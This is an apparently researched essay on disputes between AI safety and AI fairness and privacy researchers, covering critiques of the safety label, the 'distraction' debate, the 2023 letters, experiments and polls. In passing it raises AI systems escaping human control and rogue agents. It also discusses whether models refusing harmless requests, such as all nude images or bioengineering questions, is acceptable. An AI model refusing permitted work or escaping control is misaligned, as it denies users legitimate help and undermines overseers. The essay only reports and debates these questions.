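John Duchi, a Stanford professor of statistics and electrical engineering, is known for work on local differential privacy, in which each person randomises their own data before handing it over, as in the coin-flip survey, so the collector never sees the true answers. He now leads one of the 60 projects that the UK AI Security Institute chose for its Alignment Project. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the project is called "(Mis)aligned Preferences" and will study "what data is needed for agents to reflect honest human preferences". Duchi is working on it with Ramesh Johari and Benjamin Van Roy. Van Roy has a separate grant for a mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses catastrophic risks.

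In this case the goal has changed. Wu and colleagues wanted to protect the people who supply preference data, whereas Duchi's project is about whether an agent can learn from the data what people really want. The project could succeed without making anyone's information more private.

It is harder to say whether the method has changed, because Stanford's announcement doesn't describe the mathematics or mention privacy. A connection is plausible, since in both subjects a statistician has to learn about a population from answers that may not be true. The coin-flip survey is the easier case because the researcher chose how much noise to add. People who compare two AI responses may be careless, unsure or dishonest, and nobody knows in advance how often.

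## Why did some researchers reject the safety label?

Papernot and Duchi both found a place for their work in a safety or alignment programme, which few people would have expected some years earlier. According to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, for most of a decade only a small group of people who worried about largely theoretical catastrophes used the term "AI safety". Researchers who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance thought they worked in entirely separate fields. When governments and funders stretched the term to cover those fields too, some researchers objected. Their reasons ranged from technical disagreement about what makes a system safe to deep distrust of the people who had popularised the term.

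### What accident investigators found

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* while at the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre that studies AI's effects on society. They compared three of the technical problems that Amodei and colleagues had described with real failures.

One problem is how a system can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, and the operator in the car was looking at a phone. Safety researchers study a similar problem, in which a system's supervisor is absent when needed. But Uber's managers could already guard against inattention by checking afterwards how operators had behaved. They rarely did so, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

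In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida after the system failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Safety researchers count a working override as a protection, and the driver could have overridden Autopilot, but had come to rely on it and was not ready to act. Investigators faulted how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe's other cases involve privacy. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure. Amodei and colleagues had written about side effects that a designer doesn't want, but Raji and Dobbe pointed out that a company may knowingly accept a side effect because the harm falls on other people. They doubted that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without the unusually strong protection US law gives video records. They also counted harms that occur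 before a system is running, such as low pay for people who label disturbing material.

In the last case, a cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years in IBM's Watson, which was supposed to recommend treatments. Because of privacy law, Watson's developers couldn't get patient records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles instead. Then regulators approved an important new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The programme closed before any physician had enough confidence to use Watson on real patients. Raji and Dobbe suggested that some tasks don't suit machine learning.

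They concluded that safety researchers should study companies, users and affected communities as well as algorithms, and should check their theories against real cases. They were content to keep calling this wider subject safety. Dobbe later responded to the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), writing from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering.

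A few selected cases can show that the technical categories leave something out, but not how often the omission matters. The technical failures mattered too, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive operator. Researchers who work on safety in the narrow sense also have a reason not to wait for real cases. If a system could escape human control, the first case might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

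### Safety and context

Arvind Narayanan came to AI safety from privacy research. In 2006, he and Vitaly Shmatikov worked out how to identify people in the Netflix data. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email itself may only tell an employee that a deadline is close and that the details are attached, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could only prevent this use by making the model refuse to write emails. They make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker would mostly ask ordinary biology questions, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering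 requests to guarantee that it never helped. The unlearning experiments by Li and colleagues fit this argument, since their models lost knowledge of introductory virology along with the dangerous material.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also want testers to measure how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. Using this approach, they and others judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but substantial risk in producing sexual images of people without their consent.

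Narayanan and Kapoor first gave non-consensual nude images as an exception, a kind of content that a model could recognise as harmful by itself. A reader objected that a model can't know whether the person in the picture consented. They agreed and withdrew the example, but added that a developer may still reasonably block all nude images, because refusing harmless requests for them does much less harm than refusing harmless requests for emails. They kept two other exceptions, sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text.

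This concession brings them close to their critics. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Once both sides accept this, the original essay's title is too strong, and they have to compare the downsides of particular protections.

The essay is also mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument applied less strongly to bias and accidents, and the essay says little about models that themselves behave in ways nobody wants. AI agents weaken the argument further. A model that only writes an email has no information about the attachment, but an agent that builds the fake login page, sends the email and collects the passwords has information about the whole scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor say testers should look for automated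 attacks of this kind, so that defenders have time to prepare.

Mireshghallah, another privacy researcher, also assumes that context determines whether something is harmful, but she tests whether an agent given the context can use it properly. Her work suggests that safety depends on the model as well as on the context in which it is used.

### A word from engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects that AI researchers have taken over her field's vocabulary without its methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines a system requirement as what a system must do to satisfy the people it is for, and safety as preventing the system from harming its surroundings, even when it does exactly what those people wanted. Khlaaf considers alignment a kind of requirement and thinks it should not count as part of safety.

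If a lender wants customers who will run up late fees, a model that is very good at finding them is aligned with the lender's intentions but leaves the customers worse off. A developer could include the customers' interests in the model's goals, but Khlaaf argues that engineers would still have to assess the risks separately, because well-intentioned systems also cause harm.

Such an assessment needs a description of where the system will operate. For a self-driving car, engineers might specify certain roads, speeds and weather. A general-purpose language model has no such limits, and Khlaaf argues that this makes its risks impossible to assess in full. Some borrowed methods don't suit AI at all. Engineers developed one common technique for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software usually fails because of its design, and keeps failing in the same way until somebody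 changes the design.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that engineers need to know how safe is safe enough. Protective equipment has standard levels. At the lowest, the equipment may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. By contrast, AI companies have proposed to show that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they have not given a number or defined the term.

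Khlaaf and Myers West's clearest example of a changed meaning is the "safety case". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear, defence and other fields have used safety cases for about six decades. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to set that level. Their concern is partly political. Following Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, they hold that experts should measure risks and that a democratic society should decide which to accept.

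Researchers who rejected the label fear that military officials will approve unreliable systems because the paperwork uses familiar words. They also think the new meaning of "safety" has made safety easier to mock. US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but in the same speech he called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. Khlaaf was still making the case in June 2026 on Computer Says Maybe's *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf*, whose notes accused the industry of promoting "sham" safety benchmarks.

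Khlaaf is surely right that the two fields use the word differently, but it is less clear whether AI researchers should adopt the older methods. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposals for regulating advanced AI don't address how hard it is to build safely. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves, but there is no record of failures for a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. Such a system might also do harm during development, before anyone has decided what it is for. Khlaaf would probably answer that a claim nobody can test should not reassure anyone. Many safety researchers would agree, and would see this as a reason to look for new methods or to slow down.

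Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they say that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the use of AI in defence. This may be true of some companies, but in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on existential safety, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023).

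### TESCREAL and the argument from origins

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, used Twitter to recommend Khlaaf's 2023 paper. It was about "actual safety", Gebru (2023) wrote, "rather than the co-opted 'AI safety' which is the opposite". Her own objection is more about the people who use the term, whose ideas she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series about eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

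The letters stand for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, which hopes to settle space and create new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- rationalism, a community that tries to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism and longtermism, which Ahmed and colleagues also connected with AI safety

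In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, use the language of "safety" to avoid being held accountable. They trace much of the moral thinking behind AGI to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from the movement are still widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

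The history may be correct without showing that present AI safety research is bad. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which fairness researchers use to find discrimination and judge by whether it works. Similarly, the truth of the theorem about a doctor and a model agreeing within a certain number of rounds doesn't depend on what anyone involved thinks about settling space.

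The origins of AI safety are also more mixed than the acronym suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces its culture to transhumanism and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* also traces alignment partly to mid-twentieth-century control theory. A history that began with engineers trying to keep machines under control would seem much less sinister.

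In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the term has some use, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, share assumptions that an outsider might miss. But people often hold one of the seven beliefs without the others. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Globaia's summary similarly cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views and that many people working on AI don't know of the connection. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't, whatever either thinks about the distant future.

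In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who supports AI safety research, still thinks the longtermist argument is valid but no longer likes to use it in public. He argues that if AI could kill everyone now alive within years, nobody needs a theory about future generations to want to prevent it. Some researchers distance themselves further from the movement. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a long-standing member of the existential safety community, quotes a colleague who says, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

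Torres also makes an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Häggström reports Torres's view that even safety researchers who now want to slow AI down will join the race once they think alignment is solved. Torres regards superintelligence as a harmful project even if someone can control it. A person who believes this has a good reason not to join a field whose success would make superintelligence easier to build. Häggström rejects the conclusion but concedes that the heads of three leading laboratories continued to race after signing a statement about the risk of extinction. Häggström adds that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among safety researchers until recently.

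A more modest political objection concerns who sets the agenda. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance. This objection doesn't depend on claims about anyone's intellectual ancestors, but it does depend on a judgement about how likely superintelligence is. Meredith Whittaker, a privacy advocate who was then running the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström agrees that if Whittaker is right, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, but argues that the risk is real.

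### Prison reform and the limits of testing

Some critics think certain AI systems should not exist, and worry that a debate about safety will leave no room to say so. Chen (2023), policy director of the New York research institute Data & Society, wrote about this concern in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, two weeks after the Biden administration's executive order on safe AI. Many campaigners were pleased that US Vice President Kamala Harris had just defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, but Chen thought they should be wary.

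The argument relies on a history of American prisons by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made violence by the police and courts seem legitimate as long as they followed the rules. Reformers then worked on better procedures and more professional police forces, and the prison population grew enormously. Chen fears that AI critics will similarly be able to ask whether a company has completed its audits and risk reports, but not whether it should be collecting people's data or watching its workers at all.

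For example, if a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, an auditor can ask the developer to fix them. A city that buys the improved system can then identify everyone at a protest with equal accuracy. The audit doesn't help people who object to the surveillance itself, and may make it harder for them to object.

Chen concedes that AI should be safe and that many people are doing useful work on this. The objection also applies to much fairness research. In Murakawa's account, the reformers had been reduced to asking for a fairer system, and NSF hoped its fairness grants would broaden acceptance of AI. A critic who rejects the word "safety" for this reason should be equally careful with "fairness".

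The analogy doesn't show that testing always protects the thing being tested. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* notes that early aircraft inspections developed over decades into strict rules about which aircraft may fly. Failures can also end a project, as they did in Houston. Inspection is more likely to end a project if the inspector can order a system's withdrawal. Chen's warning is most convincing where developers only have to file a report.

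### The word, the money and the institution

Jagadeesan accepted safety money and went on describing the work as fairness, while Brodkey, Tamez and Roth wrote about alignment without thanking a safety funder. Counting refusals of the safety label from only grants or only titles would misclassify some of these researchers.

Some researchers reject the narrow meaning of "safety" but not the word itself. Khlaaf and Myers West want to reconnect "AI safety" with engineering. Gebru and Torres object to AGI partly because nobody can specify what it is for, and so nobody can test it properly. They end their paper by asking researchers to work on well-defined tasks "for which we can develop safety protocols", which is close to what Khlaaf recommends.

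Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to Time, DAIR has worked on two main subjects. The first is the technology industry's dependence on workers in badly paid, insecure jobs, many of them in poorer countries. Gebru told the magazine that many people would like to believe the machine is sentient and needs no human workers. The second is the ideology of people trying to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the institute's case to the public.

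Neither subject would have fitted easily into the programmes that funded most of the researchers in this account. Safety funders wanted work on misaligned systems, and NSF's fairness programme required "computational innovation", which a study of data workers' pay would be unlikely to include. A separate institute let Gebru choose questions outside both areas. It still needs donors, who have their own preferences, so being independent of technology companies and safety funders does not make it fully independent. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* describes her forthcoming book as an argument for technology that serves more than industry and government.

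### When safety advocates dismissed fairness research

Some of the hostility began with safety advocates. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists complaints from people in AI ethics that safety advocates had called their concerns dumb, treated them as disputes about status, or ranked them as less serious than extinction. It withholds the source for the first complaint to protect the people involved, so readers can't check how typical the insult was. It also describes a fear among safety advocates that working only on algorithmic harms is like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

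In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added that both were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously leaving out the last 14 words when they quoted Hinton. Whatever the reason, the omission makes Hinton seem to have no interest in discrimination at all.

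Häggström expected the two sides to be equally hostile, but concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers complained to Häggström about being told to stop talking, but rarely about ethicists' work. Häggström belongs to the safety side, and these conversations are not a survey, but the published examples in the essay show the same pattern.

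Even so, people who already have a funder's support have less need to ask anyone to be quiet. If a grant reviewer agrees that discrimination matters less than extinction, a polite statement of that view can hurt a fairness researcher's application as much as an insult. Many people in AI ethics had also struggled for years to get attention or funding, and some had lost their jobs after raising concerns inside companies that later invested heavily in alignment.

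Häggström also speculates about why ethicists dismiss existential risk. One suggestion is that many of them see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have difficulty with a danger that would kill everyone equally. Häggström calls this the most speculative part of the essay. This speculation has the same weakness as the argument from eugenics, because explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is wrong.

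## Does concern about future risks draw attention away from present harms?

Critics argue that present harms, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, get less attention than they otherwise would because of concern about future AI risks. They reason that people and institutions can attend to only so many problems, and that future risks are taking a growing share of that attention. Whether this claim is true does not depend on the critics' motives for making it.

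The claim that concern about future risks draws attention away from present harms is hard to test because it depends on how much attention those harms would otherwise have received. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them on present harms. The next year it runs 300, with 120 on present harms and 100 on extinction. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share has fallen from 60% to 40%. Neither figure shows whether the extinction stories displaced stories on present harms. If the editors would otherwise have run only the other 200 stories, nothing was displaced, but if they would have run 300 anyway, with 180 on present harms, extinction displaced 60 stories.

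Concern about future risks could also affect attention, policy, money and talent differently. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's site, Krakovna (2018) partly accepted the criticism about media attention. Krakovna wrote that most articles on advanced AI had been alarmist pieces full of Terminators, and would have been very happy for journalists to write about current systems instead of superintelligence. But Krakovna didn't think the two fields were competing for money, and compared their funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk gave to safety research because advanced AI worried them, and they probably wouldn't have funded safety work that applied only to current systems. Krakovna also argued that the safety field was too small to have drawn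 talent away from any other field, and that someone who cared mainly about social justice would probably choose to work on algorithmic bias anyway.

This was a reasonable account in 2018, but it fits private donors better than governments. NSF has funded both fairness and safety programmes with public money, which isn't tied to one donor's concerns. The argument about talent is also weaker now that some fairness and privacy theorists hold alignment grants.

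Some critics make a more political version of the charge, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while recommending self-regulation, helps companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

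Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted the money and then caused the worry. More investment could also pay for work on current problems. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute. Their questions are fair, but they also apply to anyone who denies that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, since a lack of evidence that it had an effect doesn't show that it had none.

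### The letters of 2023

Much of the public argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all jobs and perhaps eventually replace us. In the letter's notes, it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google.

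Gebru and her co-authors criticised the letter that cited them in a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

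"None", the word Gebru and her co-authors used in their reply, was too strong. The Future of Life Institute had asked about propaganda and recommended liability for harm that AI causes, although it hadn't mentioned discrimination or the people who label data. On the day of the reply, the institute published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it described discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as deeply concerning and wrote that these and future risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges". That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a person can't care about both. But the FAQs could do little about two other things that dismayed Gebru and her co-authors, the number of computing professionals who had signed the letter and the favourable press coverage.

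In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harm that people were already experiencing, which the statement itself did not mention.

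Later that week Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, appeared on Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* with Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI. Petty talked about false arrests in Detroit after facial recognition errors, and said many women had warned of such harms for years. When a presenter asked about distraction, Tegmark strongly supported everything Petty had said. He compared the charge to telling doctors to stop preventing cancer because it distracts from preventing strokes, but added that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Petty replied that people in AI ethics had always been willing to cooperate, and it was the companies that had dismissed Gebru and closed their ethics departments.

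According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Hinton told CNN that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. When the magazine later asked whether he stood by this, he ranked the replacement of humans above bias as a concern.

Critics still cite these remarks. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Tegmark and Hinton to argue that the safety movement doesn't see racism as catastrophic enough to address. Silva ends the Tegmark quotation just before his appeal to "tackle all the issues", and cuts Hinton's sentence where Gebru and Torres did. In the full quotations, neither Tegmark nor Hinton asks anyone to ignore discrimination, though both still rank it second.

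Tegmark said that society has the resources for both kinds of work, and it probably does. Ranking one above the other does no harm while there is enough for both. But a health ministry with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on cancer and how much on strokes, and a minister who thought that one made the other "cease to even matter" would give more to the first.

FAccT's members were less combative as a group. While the conference was meeting in Chicago that June, its leaders and more than 150 researchers and policy specialists issued a statement on AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. The signatories wrote that they had long anticipated harm from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", and asked policymakers to use existing tools. They didn't mention extinction or accuse anybody of causing a distraction.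 Gebru, Raji, Dobbe, Narayanan, Kapoor and Chen signed. So did David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who are known for research on safety in the narrow sense.

### Experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge that concern about future risks draws public attention away from present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

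Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had taken real news items and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how well it was written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. This table gives the average change in ratings among people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group:

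| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm too. In Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

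The −0.42 is the only result we would expect if the displacement charge were true. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for the number of tests, this result fell just short of significance, at 0.051. They didn't find it again in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every outcome, whereas people in Study 2 had rated one outcome of each kind. The drop may well have been due to chance, but the test is worth repeating in Britain.

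Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title makes. Hoes was careful when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Others have been less careful, including in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that cites the experiments as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true".

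The ratings can't prove that, because someone who has just read about extinction can give every harm a higher score. A grant panel with money for ten projects has to choose among them, so each award to an alignment project leaves one fewer for everybody else, and a legislative committee has limited days for hearings. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but their test of the distraction hypothesis in the article relies on the ratings. Reading a single set of headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

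A much smaller survey had results similar to those of the experiments. A participant in a course on AI safety asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, varying which subject came first. Those who were asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it (a standardised effect of 0.23). The reverse order had no significant effect. People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). With so small a sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, so the survey is only weak evidence.

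Some people who want the public to take AI risk seriously have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and policy organisations and have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people. If campaigners take their advice, concern about future risks will draw more attention to some present harms, though perhaps not the ones that fairness and privacy researchers study.

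### Public concern in 2026

By 2026, Americans were worried about both present harms and future risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September, after warnings about rogue AI agents, that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

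The same pollsters had asked about everyday life in March. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year before. Some 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, and 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, that last figure was 53%. The alarm about rogue agents in between had not noticeably changed people's worries about their own lives.

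In October a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked about several risks separately. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 54% that it would increase economic inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. These worries may reinforce one another. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people in a September survey who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects.

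It is harder to say how much concern about extinction has grown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70% of American voters already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement in July 2023. Agreeing that something should be a priority isn't the same as being concerned about it, so the 70% and the 73% don't measure a trend. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that the wording changes the numbers considerably, though in all five more people were negative about AI than positive.

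These polls are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time. But they don't show whether talk of extinction reduced concern about jobs. Better AI could have made people more afraid of both unemployment and extinction, and concern about jobs might have risen even faster without the talk of extinction. The polls also leave out most of what fairness and privacy researchers study. If the public has lost interest in biased lending or leaked medical records, worries about jobs and electricity bills could be as much the reason as worries about extinction.

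### Searches, grants and laws

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the existential-risk side, looked for evidence beyond opinion surveys. He first compared Google searches before, during and after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction risk from AI. People searched for most AI ethics organisations and several leading critics at least as often after the burst as before it, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose.

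Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, but acknowledged that this was unrealistic. People may also search for a critic's name because they are more interested in the dispute than in discrimination.

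He found that the Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR in August 2023, months after the pause letter. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the new grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

Grunewald's best evidence was about policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy technology. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some support for the displacement charge, but less than it might seem, because governments have most reason to meet about risks that cross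 borders. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation, which is a sensible division of labour if those bodies do deal with them.

In October 2023, 87 organisations asked Congress to concentrate on AI's current effects, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023). Two months later the US Senate held a forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", but the witnesses included the head of Data & Society (Haven, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, 2023). In Britain, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* lists the Lords' examples of near-term security risks as cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.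 Discrimination is not among them, so a government could follow the Lords' advice in full without addressing it.

People who warn about extinction sometimes also work on present harms. In March 2026 the governor of Florida told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps. The plans included a form for reporting harm and a training course for crisis counsellors.

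The critics have stronger evidence in company policy. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. Silva points out that these frameworks deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and that most don't require safeguards when a model discriminates. Under most of these frameworks, a developer would have to act if it found that its model could help make a nerve agent, but not if it found that the model gave Black job applicants worse scores. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination.

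To establish displacement, Silva would also have to show that developers would have adopted rules on discrimination if they had worried less about catastrophe. Some companies were cutting work on discrimination before the 2023 letters. Twitter's ethics team had found that the company's image-cropping software favoured white women's faces over those of people of colour, and Elon Musk eliminated the team after he took over in 2022.

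## Did safety papers crowd out fairness and privacy papers?

Most researchers who change subject do so gradually and without announcing it, but the change shows in their papers. If safety research has displaced work on fairness and privacy, we might expect papers on those subjects to have become less common at the conferences where all three fields publish.

### Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

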